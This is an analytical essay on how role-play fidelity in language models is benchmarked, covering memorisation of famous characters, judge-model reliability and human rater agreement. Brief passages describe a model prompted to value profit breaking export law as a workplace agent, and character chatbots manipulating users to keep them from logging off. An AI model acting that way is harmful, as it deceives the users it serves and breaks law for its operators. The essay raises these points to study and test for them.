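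Models can evidently vary their answers in human-like ways when a prompt assigns them a value, including a selfish one. This result is compatible with RoleCDE for several reasons, although the two seem to conflict.

A correlation shows whether answers rise and fall together, but not whether they are at the right level. Suppose people who value power keep £8 out of £10 and people who value benevolence keep £2. If a model's characters who value power keep £4 and those who value benevolence keep £1, the correlation between values and giving could be as strong as it is in people, even though the first group gives away £6 instead of £2. A model could therefore make every selfish character too generous and still get a high correlation.

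The prompts also differ. Yehudai and colleagues' prompt gives one value and nothing that conflicts with it, whereas RoleCDE's lists three ethical norms before stating the role's value. Some models may treat the norms as advice. Running RoleCDE without the norms would show how much of the effect comes from them.

Finally, the results from personality tests suggest that filling in a questionnaire about selfishness differs from acting selfishly in a scene. Even the charity game uses only imaginary money.

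Yehudai and colleagues also replaced the stated value in the prompt with a completed values questionnaire, from which the model had to infer what sort of person had filled it in. The average correlation with human behaviour fell from 0.59 to 0.42. Most models did worse, though GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better. Inferring a value from evidence is closer to what an agent has to do when playing a character from a novel.

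### Limits worth keeping

Even when training causes a low score, removing its effect would not always be an improvement. Kovač and colleagues point out that an assistant might be safer from misuse if its values stayed the same whatever persona a user gave it. Yehudai and colleagues warn that their methods for inducing values could also produce convincing personas for fraud or disinformation.

The audience matters too. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that character chatbots are especially popular with adolescents and with elderly people who live alone. When Maeve manipulates Erawan, nobody real is deceived, but when a manipulative character wants to keep a user from logging off, the manipulation works on the user even though the character is fictional.

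Many limits reduce fidelity only slightly. A model can play a poisoner who is charming, patient and successful without giving a working recipe, and crime novelists leave that out as well. Limits on deceiving the user reduce fidelity more, because a con man who never fools the person he is talking to is a less faithful portrayal. A developer may still decide that the loss is worth it. But these arguments don't justify making Pell generous, because his refusal to forgive the debt harms nobody outside the story. A model that has him forgive it loses fidelity without making anyone safer.

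RoleCDE's roles are a harder case because many are jobs that a company might give to a working AI agent. The prompt instructs the model to play a person but doesn't specify that the situation is fictional. A model that broke export law because it was prompted to value profit would score well on RoleCDE but be dangerous in a real workplace, so a ratio of 1 is not an obvious goal.

A tester could check whether a model makes this distinction by running each dilemma twice, once as a scene in a novel and once as an instruction to an agent with access to real shipping records. If the compliance officer lets the shipment through in the novel but reports the violation in the agent task, the model can play a dishonest character without acting dishonestly in real work. If her profile makes her dishonest but she reports the violation both times, the model may be too cautious to play her faithfully.

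## Remembering a famous character versus playing one

A high score can be as ambiguous as a low one. A model that has Jean Valjean give himself up may have inferred the choice from his conscience, or it may be repeating the plot of *Les Misérables*. Critics and study guides also explain why he does it, so a model trained on them can repeat his motive just as easily. It could then pass a test of deep fidelity without using the character profile. ROLETHINK is especially vulnerable to this problem because its scenes come from *A Song of Ice and Fire*.

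Whether memory counts as cheating depends on how the score will be used. Someone who wants to chat with Sherlock Holmes benefits if the model has memorized the stories. But a developer whose users invent their own characters needs to know how well the model plays characters that weren't in its training data.

### Hiding the name

In *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, Ji-Lun Peng and Yun-Nung Chen replaced the played character's name with a placeholder. A profile of Harry Potter would list Ron and Hermione among the anonymous character's friends. After the model replied, the researchers restored the real name so that the placeholder couldn't affect the scoring.

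The table shows the average CharacterEval scores, out of 5, for consistency with the character.

| Model | Name shown | Name hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 |

Only GPT-4o's fall was statistically significant, and it was less than a tenth of a point. The significant falls were in behaviour (2.839 to 2.607) and way of talking (3.024 to 2.938), but knowledge scores should have fallen most if hiding the name had kept GPT-4o from using what it remembered.

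A second experiment makes lost memory an even less certain explanation. With the names still hidden, Peng and Chen had GPT-4o answer a personality questionnaire in character, then added the resulting four-letter personality type to its prompt. Its average score for the 43 characters in this experiment rose from 2.801 to 2.975, a gain almost twice as large as the loss from hiding the name. The type came from GPT-4o's own answers, so it added no new facts about the character. The score may therefore partly reflect how strongly the prompt encourages the model to act, and a famous name may raise the score in the same way.

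On another benchmark, RoleAgentBench, a judge model compared replies written with and without the character's name, and all three models won more often with it. But the judge's instructions favour replies that contain more knowledge and memories of the role, "the richer, the better". So a reply could win by reciting more of the plot, even if the character behaved no more like himself.

The larger problem is that the placeholder hides the character's name but leaves many other clues. In one example, Professor McGonagall asks Draco Malfoy about his first flying lesson. His name is hidden from the model, but the question still mentions Potter, Quidditch and Gryffindor, and the reply calls Potter a "mudblood-loving Gryffindor". Any model that can recall the books could identify the speaker. Peng and Chen acknowledge that models may still recognise characters from such clues. Their experiment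 therefore measures the effect of adding a name when other details of the story are already present, which may be far smaller than the effect of remembering the story.

### Hiding more than the name

*Beyond Math* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2024) replaced every character's name. In the version whose source was hardest for models to recognise, Sheldon and Amy from *The Big Bang Theory* became Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang.

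The effect of changing the names depended heavily on the task. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 32.0% when identifying speakers in a television script, but only from 56% to 52% when inferring a character's personality from a passage in a novel. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the personality task fell further, from 62% to 46%. Changing the names altered human readers' accuracy by at most 2.2 points, so the texts apparently still contained enough information to answer the questions.

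These tasks test understanding rather than role-play, and none of them requires a decision. I can only guess, but decision tests may depend on memory more than personality tests do, because a choice in a well-known scene is a single plot fact, like the speaker of a line, whereas evidence of personality is spread across a whole book.

Jiang and Ferraro also left the names in and told the models to reason from relationships, events and traits instead of recalling the speaker from memory. Accuracy fell by only about 10%, which is a reason to doubt *ACTOR*'s main safeguard, an instruction to ignore prior knowledge of the novel.

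### LifeChoice's memorisation check

For LifeChoice, Xu and colleagues replaced the names of characters, places and other entities with placeholders. They then compared books by their number of reviews on Douban, a Chinese review site, using samples of thirty. One sample consisted of books too new to be in GPT-4's training data.

GPT-4 was about as accurate on books with fewer than 5,000 reviews as on the new books, but it was markedly more accurate on books with more than 5,000. The researchers therefore used 5,000 reviews as the cutoff for the dataset.

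This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4's score didn't come mainly from memory. It also suggests that placeholders aren't enough to prevent recall of famous books, since accuracy rose with popularity even though the names were hidden. Popular novels might instead be easier because they have more predictable characters or better expert descriptions. Testing readers who don't know the books could help settle this, because their accuracy should also rise with popularity if that explanation is right.

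The samples were too small to rule out a moderate effect of memory. LifeChoice has just under four decisions per novel, so thirty novels would provide about 113 questions. At 68% accuracy, two samples of that size could differ by 12 points by chance alone.

The paper's worked examples also seem inconsistent with its cutoff, since they feature Jean Valjean, Michael Corleone and Jaime Lannister, who all come from well-known books. These may be only illustrations, but if the characters are in the dataset, the filter failed to exclude some of the most famous characters in fiction.

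More seriously, the check applies only to the version of GPT-4 that the researchers tested. The novels that were new to it are no longer new, and Xu and colleagues have put their resources online, so GPT-5.4, which scored 87% on LifeChoice in 2026, may have trained on the novels, the study guides and even the questions. Researchers would have to repeat the check on newer books to tell how much of its lead over GPT-4 comes from better inference.

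### Famous and invented characters side by side

*Fame Fades, Nature Remains* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026; since revised and retitled) compares 109 famous characters with 102 synthetic ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 condensed fan wiki pages into profiles of the famous characters. For the synthetic characters, GPT-oss-120B wrote stories from randomly combined traits, and Claude condensed those into the same template. The researchers also had a language model classify the characters as moral or immoral, so they could compare those two groups using the same profiles.

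They tested models with PersonaGym's single questions and CoSER's longer scenes. The table shows the revised paper's average CoSER scores, where higher is better.

| Model | Known | Unknown | Moral | Immoral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.67 | 23.44 | 24.88 | 18.88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.30 | 35.00 | 38.06 | 29.66 |
| Mistral-Small | 30.63 | 33.97 | 35.04 | 29.15 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 22.77 | 24.78 | 26.81 | 20.28 |
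| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.10 | 41.63 | 42.82 | 37.60 |

Every model did slightly better with unknown characters and clearly worse with immoral ones.

#### Whether fame fades

The paper's original title refers to a lead that famous characters had over synthetic ones in single questions but lost in longer scenes. In the first version, Qwen3-235B averaged 4.63 out of 5 on PersonaGym for famous characters and 4.45 for synthetic ones. That lead has nearly disappeared in the revision, where the scores are 4.66 and 4.61 and no model has a lead of more than 0.07.

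The explanation for the fading is also unclear. Jun and colleagues measured which parts of the text Qwen3-8B attended to as it wrote, using a ratio called lift:

lift = share of attention / share of the text

If the earlier dialogue makes up 40% of the text and receives 60% of the attention, its lift is 1.5. For famous characters, the lift of the earlier dialogue fell from 3.57 in six-turn scenes to 1.78 in 24-turn scenes, while the lift of the model's own output rose from 65 to 72. The first version's abstract attributes the fading to models relying more on the conversation than on memory, but its analysis of attention describes a shift from the conversation towards memory. Lift can't show which explanation is right, because attention to words the model has just written doesn't show where it learned them.

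The near-tie between known and unknown characters is still useful evidence that a model with a detailed profile can play an invented character about as well as a famous one. It doesn't show that memory is harmless in tests such as LifeChoice, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new scenes for the CoSER test, and remembering that Valjean confesses in Les Misérables is little help in playing them.

By contrast, all twelve models compared in *FURINA* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) scored higher with established characters than with synthetic ones, in both English and Chinese. The gap ranged from 0.04 points for Qwen3-8B to 19.02 for DeepSeek-R1, both in English. Turning on reasoning widened the gap in seven of eight comparisons. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models draw on what they already know about a character at the expense of the profile.

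That may be right, but each language had only five established and five synthetic characters, so a few easy roles could produce much of the gap. The scores are also relative, because a judge compares each reply with one from GPT-4.1 and gives no points for a worse reply. If GPT-4.1 is especially good at following the profiles of synthetic characters, every other model will look worse at playing them.

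#### What the moral gap consists of

On PersonaGym, models scored 0.20 to 0.36 points lower when playing immoral characters than when playing moral ones. Almost all of this gap came from the benchmark's toxicity score, which is higher for less toxic replies. The gap on that score was 1.22 to 1.88 points, while on the other four scores it never exceeded 0.14 in either direction. Like one of CharacterBench's morality scores, the toxicity score can penalise a model for playing a cruel character faithfully, so the overall gap is poor evidence that models play immoral characters less faithfully.

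The CoSER gap is harder to dismiss. On its character fidelity score alone, immoral characters were 5 to 11 points behind.

Human ratings show the same pattern, although the paper is inconsistent about which models people rated. The text names Qwen3-235B and Mistral-Small, but the results table lists Qwen3-8B instead of Qwen3-235B. The table is probably right, because a later experiment on improving immoral characters reused the same samples, and its table lists the same starting scores for Qwen3-8B.

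Raters scored immoral characters 0.13 to 0.50 points lower out of 5, even though they were instructed not to reward or penalise morality. Scores for known and unknown characters differed by at most 0.11. The sample included only about a fifth of the characters, and each output had a single rater, so these figures support the general pattern but not its exact size.

Jun and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite moral characters as immoral ones, keeping their names and other basic details. Qwen3-235B's CoSER score fell from 38.06 to 15.89. Rewriting immoral characters as moral raised its score slightly, from 29.66 to 33.13.

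The direction of these changes supports the view that a character's morality affects the score. But the rewritten villains scored almost 14 points lower than the original villains, so something besides wickedness must have lowered their scores. Claude rewrote each profile one field at a time, which may have left the parts inconsistent. A cruel version of a famous hero also contradicts the model's training data about him. Separate results for famous and synthetic characters would help show whether the model's memory of the original characters lowered the scores.

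### What each remedy loses

A tester who replaces the names can still use the author's choice as the reference answer, but a distinctive plot may reveal who the character is. A man who stole bread, spent nineteen years as a convict and became a mayor is recognisable as Valjean even with a new name. Removing more of these details makes him harder to recognise but leaves less evidence for predicting what he will do. His time as a convict, for example, is part of the reason he confesses.

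Using obscure books preserves both the evidence and the author's choice, but fewer readers know these books well enough to check the questions, and fewer experts have described their characters. A low number of reviews is only a rough sign that a model wasn't trained on a book. A name cloze test checks this more directly by masking a character's name in a passage and asking the model to fill it in. *OWL* (2025) treats success on this test as a likely sign of memorisation, partly because names are hard to guess from context. A model that fails the test could still have learned the plot from a summary.

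New books are safer until a model trains on them, so a benchmark that relied on them would need new questions for each generation of models. That would make scores from different years harder to compare.

Synthetic characters have no plot for a model to remember, but they also have no author's choices to check the model's answers against. Pell's profile, for example, doesn't settle whether he would lend his last four pounds to a brother facing the workhouse. His fear could make him keep the money or make him unable to let anyone else end up there. A novelist could choose either and make it convincing, but a tester has to leave the question out, ask readers to vote or let a language model decide.

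Famous characters can still influence how a model plays an invented one. In *Speak, Memory* (2023), Chang, Cramer and colleagues found that when ChatGPT and GPT-4 filled in the wrong name, it was more likely to come from a book they had memorised than from one they hadn't. The researchers concluded that information from memorised books leaks into other stories. A model playing Pell might similarly have him repent as Scrooge does, although nothing in Pell's profile suggests that he will.

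For established characters, a tester can estimate how much memory contributes by asking the same questions with the name alone, with a disguised profile alone, and with both. Suppose a model answers 85% of questions about Valjean correctly from his name alone, 55% from the disguised profile, and 88% from both. The 88% would be weak evidence that the model can infer his choices. The 55% would be better evidence, provided the model hadn't recognized him from the profile.

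An unpublished story would avoid most of these compromises. A novelist could write the character's history and decide what the character does next, and the tester could keep both private. The answer would then come from an author, and no model could have read it beforehand. The method would be expensive, and the tester would have to run the models without letting their developers collect the text.

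## How reliable the judges are

A test needs a scorer even if its character appeared in no model's training data. A program can mark a multiple-choice decision but not an open conversation, because Pell could refuse Mrs Dunn in many faithful ways. People could mark the conversation, but slowly. *TRACE BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, required 5,498 judgements for each of the 26 models on its leaderboard, or about 143,000 in all. At a minute each, they would take one person almost 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Most test makers therefore use a judge model, so their findings depend on how accurately it judges whether a reply fits the character.

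### Picking out the speaker

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested in *PersonaEval* whether judge models can work out who is talking. They argue that a judge can't assess how well someone plays a character if it attributes lines to the wrong person.

In each item, the judge reads two turns of dialogue, is told who speaks first, and divides its confidence among four candidates for the second speaker, using a profile of each. The wrong candidates are characters with similar profiles. Most of the 28,565 items come from CoSER's collection of novels. The rest come from Chinese scripts and from videos in which experts explain a subject to five kinds of audience, so the video items have five candidates.

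| Who answered | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o | 40.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.4% |
| People (50 selected items only) | 90.8% |

These figures come from a filtered set of harder items, not from ordinary dialogue. Zhou and colleagues started with more than 110,000 items and kept about a quarter, after removing very short replies and every item on which the model Qwen-max had more than 50% confidence in the right answer. If Gemini 2.5 Pro got 95% of the discarded items right, for example, its accuracy on the full set would be about 88%.

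The human figure comes from yet another set of items. Twenty students answered 50 questions that DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong, so DeepSeek-R1 would have scored zero on them. People wouldn't necessarily do even better on the whole benchmark, although Zhou and colleagues believe they would. A model is likely to be confidently wrong when a line contains a misleading clue, which a person may see through. It is more likely to be unsure when a line could belong to anyone, and people would have to guess at those lines too.

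Some of the answers are also doubtful. One published example, from *A Storm of Swords*, marks Tywin Lannister as the correct speaker, although the accompanying analysis points to his son Tyrion. The example also lists Tywin twice, under slightly different names. Looking for items that a strong model gets confidently "wrong" tends to turn up mistakes like this.

Still, in one of the errors, a June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more weight to how a line sounded than to what the two speakers were talking about. Harry Potter thinks, "Why doesn't Ron understand how important this is?" and then says that he wants to know what Malfoy is up to. The other speaker replies that Harry is getting obsessed. Most readers would conclude that the speaker is Ron, but the model gave Hermione a 75% probability and Ron 10%, partly because the tone seemed too measured for Ron. A judge that makes the same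 mistake could easily approve of a Pell who says "a penny is a penny" and then forgives the debt.

In most role-play tests, the judge already knows who is speaking, so it doesn't need this exact skill. But attribution errors also happen in real scoring. An early version of *TRACE BENCH* began each conversation with fixed lines, including one for the character. After the first round, the scoring model had marked 758 requirements as met or violated based on that line alone, although the tested model hadn't written it. These were 19% of its first-round verdicts.

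PersonaEval also found that models ByteDance had fine-tuned for role-play were worse judges than the general models they were based on, so a good role-player isn't necessarily a good judge. Training in reasoning seems to help more. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 54.0%, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 37.7%. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. Accuracy rose from 38.2% to 43.4% even between two versions of DeepSeek-V3 released three months apart.

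### Splitting the verdict into parts

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, blame many judging errors on the request for a single overall score, which lets a fluent or helpful reply pass as a faithful one. Their method, PRISM, has the judge consider three dimensions separately:

- task framing, or what the reply is trying to do
- interpersonal stance, or how the speaker treats the other person
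- linguistic style, or how the speaker words it

Each dimension has three labels, for a reply that is aligned with the character, mixed or unclear, or opposed to the character. For the stance of a very agreeable character, the aligned label describes someone warm and accommodating, and the opposed label describes someone blunt. PRISM measures how strongly the judge model favours each label and converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1. The final score is the average probability of the aligned label:

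score = (aligned on task + aligned on stance + aligned on style) / 3

The table applies this formula to Pell's three replies to Mrs Dunn, using invented probabilities.

| Reply | Task | Stance | Style | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forgives the debt in Pell's voice | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Refuses like a customer service representative | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Refuses in Pell's voice, for her own good | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

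The reply in which Pell forgives the debt scores higher on PRISM than the one in which Pell politely refuses, because two of the three dimensions concern manner. The third reply scores highest even though it gives the wrong motive. PRISM doesn't score motives or values, so a high score is mainly evidence of surface fidelity.

#### How much better PRISM is

Li and colleagues tested judges on groups containing a matching profile and reply, plus two near misses. A judge gets a group fully right only if it scores the match above both near misses. The table shows results from the hardest of their three datasets. The last column shows results from comparing the match with one near miss at a time, with half credit for a tie.

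| Judge | Groups fully right | Pairs right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, judging directly | 44.6% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5, judging directly | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 with PRISM | 68.2% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1, judging directly | 3.9% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1 with PRISM | 60.3% | 75.9% |

Qwen2.5 with PRISM seems far ahead of GPT-5.4 on full groups, but much of this lead probably comes from ties, which the group score counts as failures. The direct judges often produce ties because they score in whole numbers from 1 to 5, while PRISM's probabilities rarely tie. Ordering the three candidates at random would get a third of the groups right, so poor judgement alone can't explain Llama's 3.9%.

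Giving half credit for ties shrinks Qwen2.5's lead over GPT-5.4 to two points. GPT-5.4 leads by 78.0 to 76.0 on a measure that compares all matches with all near misses across the dataset. A fairer comparison would let GPT-5.4 score replies out of 100.

PRISM's gains with the same model are the more convincing result. Even with half credit for ties, it raised Qwen2.5's score by 9 points and Llama's by almost 18. Its results also varied less between judge models. The direct judges' results shifted noticeably when the researchers switched from a 5-point to a 7-point scale. PRISM's main practical limitation is that it needs the judge model's internal probabilities, which developers of closed models may not provide.

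#### Whether a near miss is really a miss

In one group, the profile describes a writer called Eesha as highly agreeable, and a friend congratulates her on finishing her book. In the matching reply, she thanks him for his kindness and says it inspires her to be a better person. One near miss is a reply written for a highly extraverted Eesha, who thanks him warmly and insists on taking him out to dinner.

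A very agreeable person could easily say that too. Agreeableness and extraversion are separate traits, and many people have both. A judge could reasonably give both replies a 5, but this would count as a failure in the group score.

Li and colleagues regard the swapped replies as inconsistent by construction, and their human ratings partly support this. Three graduate students rated 50 groups and gave the matches an average of 4.21 out of 5, compared with 2.24 for the near misses. But the match received the highest rating in only 75% of the groups, compared with 98% on an easier dataset where the wrong profile is the direct opposite of the right one. Some of the near misses are therefore probably acceptable, so a perfect score on the hard dataset might not mean perfect judgement.

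### The right action for the wrong reason

A judge of deep fidelity has to notice when a character's reasons don't fit. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tested this using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. In this version, the players can bargain for up to five rounds, and neither gets anything if they don't agree.

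The researchers told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless. In the games they checked, the agents reasoned about their own or the other player's beliefs, desires and intentions before acting. Three of the co-authors and GPT-4o then read 162 samples and judged whether the action followed from the reasoning and whether the reasoning suited the assigned attitude.

GPT-4o's verdicts correlated with human verdicts at only 0.28 on average. The correlation was 0.52 for whether a proposer's offer followed from its reasoning, but 0.03 for whether a responder's reasoning suited its attitude. Yadav and colleagues call the problem an "action-centric outcome bias", meaning that GPT-4o often based its verdict on the final decision and overlooked incoherent reasoning that the human judges penalised.

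Suppose a selfless player reasons that it deserves most of the money, then accepts a small share. A judge with this bias would approve because the acceptance looks selfless. It would also tend to approve of a Pell who refuses Mrs Dunn for the wrong reason. Adding a motivation score to the rubric would help little if the judge inferred the motive from the action.

The study tested only one judge, an old model, so newer ones may do better. The human judges were also less reliable on attitudes than on actions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the co-authors scored 0.77 and 0.75 when judging actions but only 0.26 and 0.38 when judging attitudes. When a responder had reasoned only about the other player, the co-authors' agreement about the responder's attitude fell to −0.19, worse than chance.

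Unreliable ratings limit how well any judge can do:

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of the human ratings)

Reliability here is the correlation that the ratings would have with those of a second, similar group of people. If it were 0.5, even a perfect judge's correlation with the ratings would be only about 0.71. If it were close to zero, a correlation of 0.03 would be almost no evidence about the judge. The result for offers is stronger evidence against GPT-4o than the result for attitudes, even though the correlation for attitudes is much lower, because people agreed fairly well about offers and GPT-4o still matched them only moderately.

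### Why agreement figures vary so much

By contrast, EvolvingWorld reports high agreement between its judge and human annotators, as did InCharacter for the easier task of rating traits. But agreement depends partly on how different the compared models or replies are.

Suppose a judge's score for a conversation is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 5 points out of 100. If one model is really *d* points better than another, the chance that the judge prefers it in a single comparison is:

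P(correct) = Φ(d / (5√2))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap into a probability.

| Real difference between the models | Judge prefers the better one |
| --- | --- |
| 20 points | 99.8% |
| 5 points | 76% |
| 2 points | 61% |

The judge is equally accurate in all three rows, but it would look almost perfect to a researcher comparing a strong model with a weak one and only somewhat better than chance to one comparing two strong models. EvolvingWorld includes models that are more than 20 points apart on motivation-driven behaviour. High agreement on such models is good evidence that the judge can recognise a poor portrayal, but much weaker evidence that it can tell a good portrayal from a slightly better one.

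Averaging also helps. Over 100 conversations per model, this judge's random error would shrink from 5 points to 0.5, and it would detect the 2-point difference 99.8% of the time. A benchmark can therefore rank models reliably even if its individual scores are unreliable. But averaging reduces only random error. If the judge consistently scores warm characters higher, averaging over 100 conversations will make it more likely to rank the generous Pell first.

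#### Telling similar replies apart

The problem is worst in training, where a judge has to compare replies from the same model. The researchers behind *CPO* generated 16 replies to each message and used the judge's scores as rewards. They point out that a judge might give the same reply 0.8 on one occasion and 0.7 or 0.9 on another. A common training method then rescales the scores:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

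Suppose a model writes four equally good replies, and the judge happens to give three of them 0.8 and the fourth 0.7. The average is 0.775 and the standard deviation is about 0.043, so the fourth reply gets an advantage of −1.73. It would get the same advantage if the judge had given it 0 and the others 1, so the training would discourage a good reply as strongly as a terrible one.

CPO instead shows the judge all the replies together and has it score them relative to one another, which raised agreement with people by up to 20%. This makes sense because it is easier to say which of two versions of Pell is grumpier than to rate either out of 10. However, a comparison doesn't show whether any of the replies is faithful, since one would still come first even if Pell forgave the debt in all 16.

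Selecting which human verdicts to keep can also make a judge look more reliable. In CPO's separate human evaluation, three graduate students compared pairs of conversations, choosing one or calling a tie. The researchers discarded a pair if all three students gave different answers. This is reasonable, but it removes some of the closest calls. Keeping only unanimous verdicts would remove more of them, so a judge probably agrees with people less often on other pairs than on unanimous ones.

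### Scores without evidence

CharacterBench uses targeted questions because an ordinary conversation may contain no evidence about the quality being scored. A judge asked to rate Pell's values after a chat about the weather will still give a number, probably based on how convincing he seemed overall.

*TRACE BENCH* calls this "evaluation blindness". It also describes "criterion entanglement", in which a judge forms one overall impression of fluency, length, drama and fidelity instead of assessing each separately. This may be one reason AdaMARP's scores for style and motivation are so hard to tell apart.

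#### A checklist and an active questioner

The benchmark first turns each character profile into a fixed checklist of about 27 items on average. Another model, the user agent, then plays someone the character knows. It chats naturally while privately tracking the checklist, and steers the conversation towards items it hasn't yet tested.

One character is Mateo Vilar, an accounting director at the port of Barcelona. The user agent plays a distant cousin who wants him to release a shipment now and deal with the tax later. Vilar's checklist has 33 items, including keeping work and family separate, checking documents before quoting figures, and staying calm under pressure.

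The user agent marks each item as completed, failed, or abandoned if it can't test the item naturally. It must attach evidence from the conversation and can't finish until every item has a verdict. One violation permanently fails an item, even if the character behaves correctly before and after it.

To compare this method with free chat, the researchers made checklists for 95 published conversations with M2, a model from MiniMax. They then had the user agent talk to M2 in the same roles.

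| | Free chat | *TRACE BENCH* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages per conversation | 102 | 65 at most |
| Profile points tested | 73.74% | 99.91% |
| Violations found | 24 | 185 |
| Share of tested points that M2 satisfied | 97% | 83% |

The method partly guarantees the 99.91%, because the conversation continues until the agent has dealt with every item. The violations are more informative. Judging only the free chats would have suggested that M2 almost never broke character, because those chats rarely included the situations in which it would.

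Some of the free chats received very high scores. One averaged 99.5 although it covered only five of the character's nine profile points and never mentioned his mafia secrets. The researchers chose this example and four others to illustrate the problem, so the five cases don't show how common it is. A high score may also be fair for the parts of the profile that did come up.

#### How far to trust the checklist

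The method still depends on a judge model, because the user agent is one. Seven people reviewed 600 of its verdicts, and their majority agreed with it 93% of the time. That figure overstates the agent's reliability, because models passed about 85% of the items on average. An agent that marked every item as completed would therefore have agreed with people about 85% of the time. After a rough correction for chance, the agreement is about 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is still good. The reviewers probably helped build the benchmark, since the credits list seven team members under human evaluation.

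Six models ranked in the same order with each of three user agents, though one model's overall score varied by almost 6 points. Scores also depend on how hard the agent tests the model. When the researchers gave the agent lines of questioning that had previously exposed failures, all 26 models scored lower on character consistency, by 8.5 points on average, even though the requirements were the same. A model's checklist score is therefore meaningful only when compared with scores from the same kind of questioning.

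The checklist was meant to keep fidelity separate from other qualities, but the overall score partly mixes them again because half of its weight goes to language quality, length and variety. M2-HER and Ministral-3-14B both scored 87.82 on character consistency, but their overall scores were 91.03 and 78.55. The character consistency score is therefore a better measure of fidelity.

A checklist also works best for requirements that are visible in the conversation. It can record that Mateo refuses to release the shipment, but not whether he refuses because he believes in clean accounts or because he is afraid of losing his job. Testing his motive would require a situation, such as the brother's offer to pay Mrs Dunn's debt, in which those two reasons lead to different actions.

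### When people disagree

Researchers usually treat human ratings as the standard for a judge model, but people disagree about characters too. The table shows how well human raters agreed in three of these studies. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *TRACE BENCH* | Whether the character met a checklist item | 0.73 |
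| Li and colleagues | Fit with a trait, when the wrong profile was its opposite | 0.69 |
| Li and colleagues | Fit with a trait, when the wrong answers were near misses | 0.57 |
| Yadav and colleagues | Whether an action followed from the reasoning | 0.75 to 0.77 |
| Yadav and colleagues | Whether the reasoning suited the assigned attitude | 0.26 to 0.38 |

The studies estimate chance agreement in different ways, so comparing rows is safer within a study than between studies. Yadav and colleagues' results are the most relevant to deep fidelity. Their raters agreed much less about whether an agent's reasoning suited its attitude than about whether its action followed from its reasoning. If this holds for other tests, human ratings will be least reliable for motives and values, where researchers most need them to check their judge models.

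The choice of raters may hide some of the disagreement. Yadav and colleagues used co-authors, and Li and colleagues used graduate students who work on language models. These raters probably share the researchers' understanding of the task, so readers who know only the character might agree less. Even on PersonaEval, where each question has one official answer, individual volunteers scored from 82% to 98%.

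Raters may disagree because the instructions were vague or someone was careless, and better training could fix that. They may also disagree because a reply supports more than one reading. When Pell says he is refusing for Mrs Dunn's own good, some readers will think the model has misunderstood the character, while others will think Pell is hiding his fear. Further instructions might produce more agreement here, but only by telling raters which reading to choose.

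A majority vote hides how much the raters disagree. Suppose four of seven raters say that Pell's motive is wrong and three say that it is a cover story. A judge model that agrees with the three is marked wrong, just as it would be if all seven had disagreed with it. A fairer method would be to have the judge estimate the probability that the motive is wrong and compare this with the share of raters who think so. An estimate of 60% would be close to the raters' 57%, while a judge that was certain either way would be far off.
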